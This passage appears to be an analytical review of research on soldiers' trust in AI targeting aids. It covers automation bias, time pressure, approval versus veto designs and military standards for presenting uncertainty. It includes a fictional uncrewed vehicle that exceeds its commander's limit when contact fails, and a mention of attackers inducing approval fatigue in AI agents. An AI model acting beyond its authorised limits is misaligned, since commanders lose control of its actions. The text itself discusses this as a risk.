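The public sample came from the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the same task to about 1,000 adults in each country, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with moderate scores and 16 percent for those with the highest scores.

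Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. They argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little are overconfident in it, and those who know a lot understand its uses and limits.

However, the curve shows how often people switched, and switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The best-informed people switched less than the least-informed, but that alone cannot support the paper's description of the first group as balanced and the second as averse. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. Among their switches between right and wrong answers, the share that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 percent for those with little background in AI to nearly 70 percent for those with the most.

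Few people scored near the top of the scale. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was about 0.9, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The researchers also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with more background may have differed in other ways, such as general education or patience with puzzles. But if the curve describes how people learn, a short introductory course could make wary recruits overconfident, and an army would have to continue training well beyond that point.

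### Evidence from Israeli and Australian forces

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) gives stronger evidence of aversion. This *Journal of Conflict Resolution* article, whose abstract Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), covers two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt a real targeting aid's interface and functions and tested how it affected combat decisions. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. When the aid explained its recommendations, aversion fell and people evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully.

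An operator should require stronger evidence when a false alarm would do more harm, so her reluctance to approve such a strike may be justified. It counts as aversion only if she would have accepted the same recommendation from human analysts, and it is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable as they are. Explanations that reduce aversion improve decisions only if they make people more willing to accept good recommendations but not bad ones.

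The result counts against the assumption that soldiers naturally defer to machines. One of the researchers objects in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that writers often assert automation bias in targeting without empirical evidence, and that repetition may turn the claim into conventional wisdom. Still, people who reject a machine's advice in an experiment may behave differently in a headquarters that expects them to approve dozens of targets a day.

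Australian trainee officers seem to have ignored a decision aid in one experiment. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainees in August and September 2024. Each trainee watched 12 short clips in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The trainees aimed a simulated remote-controlled gun to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission, and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

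Correct labels could have prevented many mistakes. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, they imply that in one series of clearer clips the trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 percent when he had a camera, because many of them shot him.

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. They had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them, and people may prefer what they can see for themselves to a machine's labels. The study had no group without the warning, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. With only 81 participants, it could also have missed a moderate effect. It does suggest that a general warning about errors is a poor substitute for telling operators how often and in what conditions they happen.

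### What senior officers say they trust

These experiments measured behaviour, whereas *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examined officers' attitudes. In October 2023, Lushenko, of the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, mostly aged 36 to 55. The American military draws its future generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read about hypothetical AI technologies in a large war and rated their trust in each. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilian casualties and the rules governing it. This method, a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes people's ratings.

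On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when the technology was used to collect intelligence, 0.66 when it was used to protect forces, and lower when it was used for strikes. Officers also trusted systems more when humans kept some control and when the systems were under international regulation. Lushenko argues that these results contradict the view that service members defer to machines uncritically.

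The survey shows that officers distinguish between kinds of AI, but it cannot show whether they trust AI too much or too little. The technologies were hypothetical, so they had no actual reliability to compare with the officers' trust. The officers also read a statement of how precise each technology was, which an operator in the field may not have.

Officers' attitudes also do not determine what they will do. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members question the merits of human-machine teaming in a war with a near-peer enemy. Yet Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns of the opposite problem to aversion, in which officers authorise tools they have no confidence in. Operators may then take that approval as a sign that the system works.

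### Why experience may not correct trust

To correct their trust through experience, operators need to know which advice caused which result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what happens when results come only after a series of decisions. Their participants were 26 people who played video games, and the researchers do not describe them as military.

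In a naval game, each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. They made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and had 30 seconds to make each one. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send in defence, and another recommended how many to send on the attack. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending aircraft immediately and in batches, although players scored better when they sent them late and gradually. The timing of attacks mattered less.

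After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. Some changed their defence, but frequently not in the way that would have helped most. They therefore overruled the adviser whose advice mattered less, while the more harmful advice continued to influence their play.

Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution, but they inferred it from how people played. They asked players about their trust in each adviser and about its mistakes but did not analyse the answers, so they cannot rule out that a player who delayed an attack was keeping aircraft in reserve. Their "best" strategy was only the one that scored highest in these games. The problem they describe is still serious for targeting. If a strike goes wrong and the assessment arrives three days later, staff may blame the classifier for an error that came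 from an old map, then distrust its correct labels and keep using the map.

### What training has been shown to change

None of these experiments gave training to some personnel and withheld it from others, so none shows that training reduces automation bias or algorithm aversion. A direct test would randomly assign cadets to different courses, then give them advice of known and varying reliability. It would have to count the wrong advice they accepted separately from the right advice they rejected, and include cases in which the software missed something.

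There is better evidence that telling people about a machine's testing changes what they do, because the experimenters assigned descriptions of the testing at random. Both the cadets and the full nine-country sample responded to them. However, Horowitz and Kahn found that the descriptions mattered less to people whose general trust in AI was below average. A briefing on test results may therefore have the least effect on the operators most likely to distrust a reliable aid.

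Practice with a machine that never fails may also lead people to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. They also cite a 2025 review that favours designs which make people check a machine's output independently. These findings suggest that exercises should include realistic failures, give operators some means of detecting them, and show operators promptly after each case which advice was wrong. The military experiments have not tested whether operators would carry habits from such exercises into combat.

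Training can also conflict with orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures may tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who has learned to doubt the algorithm's flags in a valley with few hostile vehicles may still have to confirm them, and the commanders who set the procedure would then have caused the resulting errors.

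## How does the time available change the decision, and who can change the time?

Even an operator who knows exactly how far to trust a flag needs time to check it. The operator in the truck case has one minute, and other people had largely determined that limit before the footage reached her screen.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the drone's camera first caught the truck eight minutes before it was due at the village.

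| Stage | Time taken | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: the camera gets a clear view | 1 minute | Whoever plans the drone's route and height |
| Machine processing: software finds and labels the truck | 10 seconds | Engineers |
| Transmission: the footage passes through headquarters to her screen | 5 minutes 50 seconds | Headquarters staff |
| Human judgement | 45 seconds | The commander who sets her caseload |
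| Execution: the battery fires and the shells land | 15 seconds | The battery's commander |

Her decision time frame covers only human judgement and execution. The forty-second radio call takes up nearly all the time she has for judgement.

She would gain nine seconds if engineers made the software ten times faster, and five minutes if headquarters passed on the footage in fifty seconds. An army that wanted to give her more time would therefore gain much more from a rule about forwarding footage than from faster software. Her commander could also move the deadline by letting the truck drive through the village and deciding again on the far side.

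### When faster software leaves less time

If analysts who search video by eye find three suspicious vehicles an hour, one officer reviewing them all can spend twenty minutes on each. If the army then installs software that finds sixty an hour, and the same officer has to review them all, each gets one minute. If the army instead uses the software only to find the same three vehicles sooner, the officer has more time than before. The commander decides whether to use the time the software saves for judging each vehicle or for finding more targets.

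The number of reviewers a force needs is the number of cases per hour multiplied by the hours each case takes. Sixty cases an hour at five minutes each require 60 × 5/60 = 5 reviewers, with no spare time. With four reviewers, either the backlog grows by twelve cases an hour or each case gets only four minutes.

Five reviewers would also be too few in practice, because cases don't arrive evenly. In a standard queueing model, where cases arrive at random and review times vary widely around five minutes, the queue for five reviewers grows without limit. With six reviewers, a case waits about three minutes on average, and with seven, a little under one minute. A truck one minute from a village can't wait three minutes, so a force that staffs for the average will run out of time on many urgent cases or rush them. The force could instead raise the threshold for flags, which would leave fewer cases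 to review but miss more targets.

### How much accuracy time buys

A simple model of a longer look treats it as a series of independent glimpses, each of which adds a little evidence about whether a vehicle is hostile. The total difference between hostile and harmless vehicles grows in proportion to the number of glimpses. Random error grows only with the square root of that number, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Sensitivity, d', is the difference divided by the error, so it grows with the square root of time:

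$$d'(t)=d'(T)\sqrt{\frac{t}{T}}$$

Here T is a length of time for which the person's sensitivity is known, and t is the time actually available.

An analyst who reaches a d' of 2.3 in five minutes is right about 87 percent of the time without any aid, if half the vehicles are hostile and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With 57 seconds, about a fifth as long, her d' falls to 1.0 and her accuracy to about 69 percent. One more minute would then raise her accuracy by about seven percentage points, compared with only about two if she already had five minutes.

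The formula is an idealisation. The tenth second of grainy video mostly repeats the ninth, so accuracy may level off much earlier than the formula predicts. Other evidence arrives all at once. After thirty seconds the radio call has provided no information, but after forty it may have settled the matter. For planning, knowing which checks fit into the available time is therefore more useful than knowing the number of seconds.

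People also decide differently when they are hurried. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, review models in which a person collects evidence until it reaches a threshold, which may drop when time is short. A hurried operator may then decide on less evidence than she had time to collect. Stress can begin before the deadline arrives, and it narrows attention and makes people stick to their first choice. Experience helps, since experts often develop rules of thumb that work well under uncertainty. But Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful human command* that practice can speed up a fighter pilot's trained responses only to a point, and that nobody can speed up deliberate reasoning about whether an act is right.

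The square-root model also suggests that people have good reason to rely more on a machine when they are short of time. With five minutes, the analyst is as sensitive as a decision aid with a d' of 2.3, but with 57 seconds she is much less sensitive than the aid and should usually follow it when they disagree. Relying more on the aid under time pressure is therefore not in itself automation bias.

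### Seconds in air defence, days in planned strikes

In air defence, the attacker largely determines how long the crew has to decide. If a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away and the missile flies at 1,000 metres per second, it arrives in 25 seconds. If software needs three seconds to classify the missile and the ship's interceptor needs ten to reach it, the crew has at most twelve seconds to decide. A hypersonic missile at 1,700 metres per second would leave them less than two seconds.

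Navies deal with this by deciding beforehand where a machine may act alone. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, crews use the Goalkeeper gun's autonomous mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Someone has therefore judged the type of location and target in advance, even though the crew doesn't judge each missile.

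A planned strike on a building allows hours or days. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that counts 24 stages between a political decision to go to war and an attack. If a reviewer gets only a minute for such a target, that is usually because of how many targets the commander wants and how many reviewers there are, and rarely because of the enemy. The truck is a mixed case, because its driver sets the deadline but headquarters uses up most of the time.

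Operations can also be too slow for people. Devitt points to long undersea surveillance missions, in which so little happens that nobody could stay attentive. One remedy is to have the machine alert a person when something changes. The Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel, sails by itself and hands over to a remote operator when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. The operator doesn't have to watch constantly, but depends on the vessel to detect what matters.

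### Does time pressure make people follow the machine?

*Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI, cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. One of the research groups it cites describes the findings as mixed. The experiments differ in when people see the advice, which may explain much of the disagreement.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people online logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. A choice scored 1 if it was the best medicine, 0.5 if it was acceptable and 0 if it was wrong. The AI's advice scored 0.70 on average. Some participants saw advice with the puzzle, others only after giving a first answer, and a smaller group got none. Half of the participants saw two timers on the screen, one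 of them for a recommended maximum of sixty seconds per puzzle.

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Score without advice | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Score with advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Score with advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Followed wrong or inferior advice, advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Followed wrong or inferior advice, advice after a first answer | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per puzzle, advice first | 76 | 41 |
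| Seconds per puzzle, advice after a first answer | 79 | 55 |

When advice came first, the timers made people much more likely to follow bad advice, yet their scores fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people without advice. Following the machine was therefore a fairly good way to save time in this task. It would be a worse choice with a less accurate machine, or where one wrong answer could kill civilians.

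In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were switched off, and the increase in reliance was too small to be statistically significant. If operators behave the same way, habits from a hectic week could persist into a quiet one. However, the puzzles were fictional, the participants were not experts, and exceeding the sixty seconds had no consequences.

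*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), a study with funding from the British defence laboratory Dstl, used a task closer to a military one. It analysed results from 17 people who watched a simulated drone flight in poor light through a virtual-reality headset. When a frame appeared around an object, participants had 2.5 seconds to say whether it was a target. In some blocks, the frame was immediately coloured red or blue to show the AI's verdict, which was right 78 percent of the time. In others, the colour appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds after the frame, and the verdict was right 90 percent of the time.

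When the AI was wrong, participants still answered correctly 50.2 percent of the time with the fast AI and 61.1 percent with the slow one. Baker and colleagues conclude that an instant cue causes "blind compliance", while a delayed one gives people time to form their own view. But the slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and reliability. "Blind compliance" is also too strong, because people who followed every wrong cue would have scored close to zero, not 50 percent.

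Baker and colleagues also combined the individual answers into simulated teams of eight. These teams were right only 74 percent of the time when the fast AI was wrong, but always right when the slow AI was wrong. Each participant saw only about fifteen wrong cues from the slow AI, so the perfect score may not be reliable. The weaker result for the fast AI still matters to anyone who plans to add reviewers, because people who see the same quick cue tend to make the same mistakes, and a larger team then corrects fewer of them.

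Experts under time pressure also rely on a machine, though less dramatically. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in twenty images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the time limit. In about 7 percent of the aided cases, experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong assessment after wrong advice. The time limit made these errors larger but not more frequent. Overall, the experts did better with the AI than without it.

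By contrast, other experiments suggest that time pressure can reduce reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which participants answered first, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but less time for the revision usually reduced it.

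The most likely explanation is that people short of time give whichever answer takes less effort. They can accept advice already on the screen, or keep an answer they have already given, faster than they can check or reconsider it. This may partly explain why the West Point cadets, who were also short of time and answered before they saw any advice, so rarely changed their answers.

### Why accepting advice can be rational

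Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the effort of checking as a cost. In their model, a person who wants the best result should accept the machine's advice whenever

$$P_{AI}\ \ge\ P_H-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

P_AI is the probability that the machine is right, and P_H is the probability that the person would be right after working the case out alone. λ is the cost of that work, γ the reward for a correct decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. If γ and β are both 1 and λ is 0.2, accepting the machine's advice is worthwhile even if the machine is up to ten percentage points less accurate than the person.

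For an operator with a queue, much of λ is the time she takes from the next case. A commander who praises her for clearing the queue raises λ, and she may then accept labels she could have corrected. The values of γ and β depend on the stakes as she experiences them. In targeting, both should be so large that effort hardly matters, but they may be small for an operator who never learns what her shells hit.

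Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to thirty distorted images. Participants could accept the AI's label or work out their own. Those who were paid for each correct answer accepted the label in 50.5 percent of cases. Another group was offered a bonus for correct independent work on images where the AI had low confidence, which cut acceptance to 19.9 percent. On images where people tend to outperform the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9 to 57.3 percent. Overall accuracy rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, and participants finished about 24 images instead of 25.

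A bonus for independent work on every image slightly lowered overall accuracy, as participants often chose to work alone and then entered the AI's answer anyway. Targeting staffs could expect something similar if their commanders counted how often they disagreed with the software. Everyone in the experiment had the same time limit, so it shows how incentives work under time pressure but not how time pressure itself affects decisions.

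### Approval, veto and silence

Designers also choose what a machine does while it waits for a person. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO-accredited air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) compare "management by consent", where the machine acts only if a person approves, with "management by exception", where it acts unless a person vetoes. They argue for consent, except when there is almost no time, because it keeps the operator engaged and so reduces automation bias. They report no trial of this, and none of the experiments above compared the two arrangements.

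Veto and approval suit different jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces one idea of human oversight to aviation, where a person prevents unintended harm, and another to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions. Someone with a veto mainly watches for trouble, whereas someone who approves has to decide whether each action should go ahead. A targeting operator often has to do both within the same minute.

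The difference between requiring an operator's approval and giving her only a veto matters most when she doesn't answer. Suppose software flags a hundred vehicles and she has time to judge only sixty. The other forty drive on if the system needs her approval, but all of them come under fire if she has only a veto. In the valley where 82 percent of flags are right, those forty include about 33 hostile vehicles and seven harmless ones. In the valley where 26 percent are right, they include about ten hostile vehicles and thirty harmless ones, so a veto arrangement would lead to attacks on about thirty harmless vehicles that nobody had looked at.

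A veto is defensible for a ship under missile attack on open water, because few harmless objects fly at a warship at 1,000 metres per second and a missile that gets through may kill the crew. It is much harder to defend when the same navy operates in a strait with many airliners overhead.

If the operator doesn't answer, the system could keep tracking the vehicle, pass the question to another operator or ask again later, rather than fire or drop the target. Some civilian software for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, already gives people more than two choices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's platform can hand control back to a person who wants to change a proposed action or add context, and how LangChain's lets the person approve, edit or reject it. The equivalent in the truck case would be a button that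 keeps the drone tracking the truck while the operator asks for more information.

People who get used to confirmation prompts start to approve without looking, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls approval fatigue. The AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic identify this as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately. An enemy could try the same against a targeting staff by sending out cheap decoys until the reviewers approved by habit.

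### Slowing people down, and what it costs

Showing operators the advice only after they have made a first judgement slows them down. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people followed bad advice less often this way, but took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. A staff with a fixed caseload would need about a third more reviewers to use this method without taking longer. The method may also lead experts to ignore good advice, because they have already put effort into their own answer.

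The extra time seems to help some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who often followed bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored about 70 percent when they answered before seeing the advice and 55 percent when they saw the advice first. The others were no more accurate when they answered first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a force might reserve the slower method for difficult cases and for operators who tend to follow bad advice.

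In the truck case, hiding the label at first would achieve little. The operator sees the truck only because the software flagged it, so she can guess the label. Headquarters would have to mix unflagged vehicles into her queue to make her first judgement independent, and those would also take time to review.

A forced pause, such as a "confirm" button that stays locked for twenty seconds, would prevent reflex approvals. But it wouldn't make her look at anything, and it would use up nearly half of her 45 seconds. A lock that opened only once she had recorded the answer to her radio call would be more useful, because she would have more evidence before she could confirm.

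A limit on caseload protects all of these measures. If each operator may receive no more than ten cases an hour, she has six minutes for each, however fast the software runs. The limit also has to specify what happens to the eleventh case, because if that case goes through unreviewed, the limit protects only the operator.

### Patterns for dividing a task over time

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has turned such choices into team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of who does what and when. Each pattern also marks which parts of a task are morally sensitive. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate several patterns with a surveillance drone. Flying low gives the drone a better view but intrudes on the privacy of anyone below. The table applies the main patterns to this drone.

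| Pattern | What happens with the drone | When the person needs time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint decision | Software compares options, and the operator chooses the height with its help | During the decision |
| Monitoring and takeover | The drone flies low by itself until the operator sees civilians and takes over | Throughout the flight |
| Decision in advance | Before take-off, the operator forbids low flight over civilians | Before the flight |
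| Advance decision by several people | A commander and a briefing officer set the limits together | Before the flight |
| Advance decision with a final check | People set limits beforehand, and the operator confirms at the last moment | Before and during the flight |
| Machine alert | The drone recognises that civilians are present and asks the operator to decide | At short notice |
| Artificial moral agent | The drone weighs privacy against safety and chooses the height | Before the flight, to set the values it uses |

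Monitoring and takeover is less safe than it looks, because the operator has to stay alert for hours and then understand the scene within seconds. With a machine alert, the operator doesn't have to keep watch, but no person makes the decision if the drone fails to recognise the civilians. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that the patterns support human control but don't guarantee it. They also note that researchers generally regard artificial moral agents as an immature technology.

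Eight soldiers then worked with a robot in a virtual search-and-rescue mission. Several said that human control was important but shouldn't mean approving many of the robot's actions, because that would add to their workload. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The designers responded with a requirement to limit communication and suggested making more decisions before the mission. These changes reduce the soldiers' workload but don't help them know what the robot is doing.

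Neerincx and colleagues, also from TNO, recommend planning when people can intervene, especially in ethically sensitive decisions. They also recommend "plays", coordinated routines that a team rehearses and can start with a short command, as in sport. A play for the truck case might send the second drone as soon as software flags any vehicle near a village, without waiting for the operator to ask. Their guidelines come from existing research and two expert workshops, and nobody has yet tested them as a set.

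### Is it enough to decide in advance?

Devitt argues for advance decisions by analogy with medicine. A patient can sign an advance care directive that tells doctors what to do when the patient can no longer decide. Commanders could similarly write an "advance control directive" that authorises an autonomous system to take certain actions in certain circumstances. They would deliberate beforehand, with expert advice and without time pressure.

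Before the directive, commanders would spend a long time working with the system during development, exercises and trials. Engineers would slow down fast actions in simulation so that people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones so that people could follow them. They would also run a swarm of robots through many risky situations and show commanders the results. Investigators could later compare what the system did with what the directive allowed. Devitt calls this arrangement meaningful human command, because people stay responsible without controlling every action as it happens.

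*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a looser arrangement. It builds on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. A machine would get the same kind of order and act on its own initiative within it.

In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed and to report back if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7 percent detour, and the vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the order was to save the soldier's life, and the commander approves once the link returns.

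In this example, the vehicle exceeded the commander's limit when nobody answered. That is probably right for an ambulance, but an armed vehicle that did the same could attack outside its authorised limits whenever it lost contact, and an enemy with a jammer can cut contact at will. A safer rule for weapons would be to narrow what the machine may do when it loses contact. Devitt's more tightly bounded directives fit this rule better than a general statement of intent does.

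Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, doesn't carry over to machines, and that other principles, such as shared understanding and initiative, carry over only in some contexts. They don't expect to predict everything a machine will do, and propose to shape its choices through constraints and preferences. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns. A commander who can't foresee an order's results can still take responsibility for it, but has less real control.

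The main objection to advance control is that people decide before they know the facts. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that the information behind a decision becomes less accurate the longer the gap before the decision applies. A commander who at dawn authorised attacks on armed pickups on the farm track couldn't know that a family would flee along it at noon. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making moral decisions as early as possible while keeping the ability to adjust them at the last moment. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Devitt quotes as the opposing view, likewise wants effective supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation.

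Hepworth and colleagues argue that an enemy won't allow time for a person to approve each step. An army that waits for approval loses the speed it bought the machine for, and a faster opponent will act first. Continuous control also needs a continuous radio link, which the opponent will try to break. Cowen and Williams make a similar argument about hypersonic weapons.

The argument is strong for a missile 25 seconds from a ship but much weaker for most attacks that a force starts itself. In those attacks, the force's own side decides how long headquarters holds the drone footage, how many cases an operator gets in an hour, and what the software does when she doesn't answer. Even against missiles, a navy can gain time, since a sensor that detects the missile at 50 kilometres instead of 25 gives the crew another 25 seconds. Allowing more time for each decision does have a military drawback,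 because some hostile trucks will reach the village. But commanders who refuse to accept that drawback are making a choice that the enemy's speed only partly explains.

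## What should a decision aid tell its operator, and what can be standardised?

The operator in the truck case has 45 seconds for judgement, and her radio call takes 40 of them. She has no time to work out what 0.87 means, how old the picture is or whether anyone has checked the track for aid convoys. Designers can save her that time if they decide beforehand how to present the answers and train her to read them.

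A force can standardise four things in its decision aids. The first is the list of items that must appear with every detection, such as the time the drone took the picture. The second is the scale or wording, so that "hostile" and 0.87 mean the same on every screen. The third is the screen layout, so that the operator finds the time of the picture in the same corner whichever drone it came from. The fourth is the data format, so that the drone's software, the computers at headquarters and the operator's screen can pass this information along without losing any of it. Even if the first three are right, the computers at headquarters may drop the time when they forward the footage, which leaves its box on the operator's screen empty.

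### Standards that armed forces already use

NATO sorts contacts into these identities: friend, assumed friend, neutral, unknown, suspect and hostile, with "pending" for a contact that nobody has assessed yet. NATO (2005) set out such identities in its agreement STANAG 1241, and has since issued a new edition. The 2014 US standard for map symbols (edition D, available from the Joint Chiefs of Staff) repeats NATO's definitions. A contact is suspect if its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality make it potentially hostile, and hostile if they show that it is a threat. The hostile label "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage".

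In the truck case, the software labelled a pickup "hostile" because its shape matched those of military pickups. By these definitions, that match is a reason to call the truck suspect but hardly enough to call it hostile. Even if the label is correct, someone still has to decide whether to fire.

The symbol standard also fixes the layout. The shape of a symbol's frame shows the contact's identity, and colour repeats it, so the identity is still clear when a soldier draws the symbol in pencil. Text around the symbol goes into lettered fields, which designers must keep in the same order even if they leave some out. The plain red frame on the operator's video is less informative, because red in the standard covers both suspect and hostile contacts, and only the frame's outline distinguishes them. Edition E of the US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022) has replaced edition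 D. The current edition of NATO's own symbol standard, APP-06, dates from October 2023 (NATO, 2023).

One of the lettered fields in edition D grades intelligence with a letter and a number. The letter rates the source, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, and the number rates the report, from 1 for confirmed by other sources to 5 for improbable. A report graded A5 comes from a completely reliable source but is probably wrong. F means that nobody can judge the source, and 6 means the same for the report. A decision aid that has just been moved to a new valley arguably deserves an F there, however well it did elsewhere. An operator who saw that grade would know that the aid was untested there rather than unreliable.

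Edition D encodes each symbol as at least twenty digits so that another computer system can receive and redraw it. NATO (2023) also publishes a catalogue of agreed standards for connecting its members' systems. But a format fixes the meaning only of the items its designers provided for. An engineer could put the software's 0.87 into the symbol's twenty-character "additional information" text field. The standard lets whoever builds the system decide what goes in that field, so two armies could exchange the number without error and still interpret it differently.

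Standards also cover screens and controls. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, cites an international standard that defines a user interface as everything in a system that gives a user information and controls for a task. When people operate a machine remotely, as the truck operator does, the interface is their only sensory link to it. Puscas therefore argues that control depends on both usability and training.

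### Fixed words for probability

American intelligence analysts must express probability with a phrase from one of two standard sets. The rule grew out of failures such as the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which, according to the National Intelligence University, used terms of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required checks on whether analysts expressed uncertainty properly, and a directive followed in 2007. Its successor, *Analytic Standards* (2015), was issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, and is still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*.

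| Phrase | Equivalent phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence, which reflects how good the analyst's grounds are, including the amount and quality of the evidence. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

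Engineers use "confidence score" for what analysts call a likelihood, and the score usually comes with no explanation of what it is based on. An aid that followed the directive would show the operator that the truck is very likely a military vehicle, and separately that confidence is low because the label rests on one camera and nobody has tested the software on this terrain.

Analysts may not use the scale much. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it, and proposes four broader bands instead of seven. Software would at least apply the scale every time. But with bands of any width, a small difference in probability can change the phrase, so a vehicle at 79 percent would get a different one from a vehicle at 81 percent.

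### A simulated drone feed

*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2023) describes a German simulation that shows what an operator might see when reviewing targets that software has recognised. Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, from the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, Airbus and a Munich software company, built it to give experts on the ethics of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) something concrete to discuss. FCAS is a European programme, and in 2023 its developers expected it to gradually replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter from 2040.

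In the scenario, an air force wants to destroy a power relay station near the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis. An uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of the main force to find the SA-22s that guard it. These are truck-mounted Russian air defence systems with guns and missiles. According to FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), a set of slides from the project's expert group, they are hard to find because the enemy may cover them with tarpaulins and many civilian and friendly trucks look similar. Some countries mount the SA-22 on German-made trucks. Two batteries of SA-22s already protect the station, and two more arrive while military convoys pass through the area and distract the viewer.

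The operator has to review as many detections as possible before the enemy finds the aircraft and shoots it down. An SA-22 can launch a missile about four to six seconds after acquiring a target. On one screen, the software has marked four objects as SA-22s, with scores of 83, 70, 65 and 62 percent. A panel for the first shows an enlarged picture with the radar and cannon marked, and has lines for the rules of engagement and intercepted signals. In the 2023 version, the operator can confirm a detection, reject it or mark it for further investigation. That version also has a heatmap showing which parts of the image led to the classification.

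The third button lets her answer honestly when she doesn't know, an option the truck operator lacks. But each detection she sends for investigation remains undecided when the aircraft is lost.

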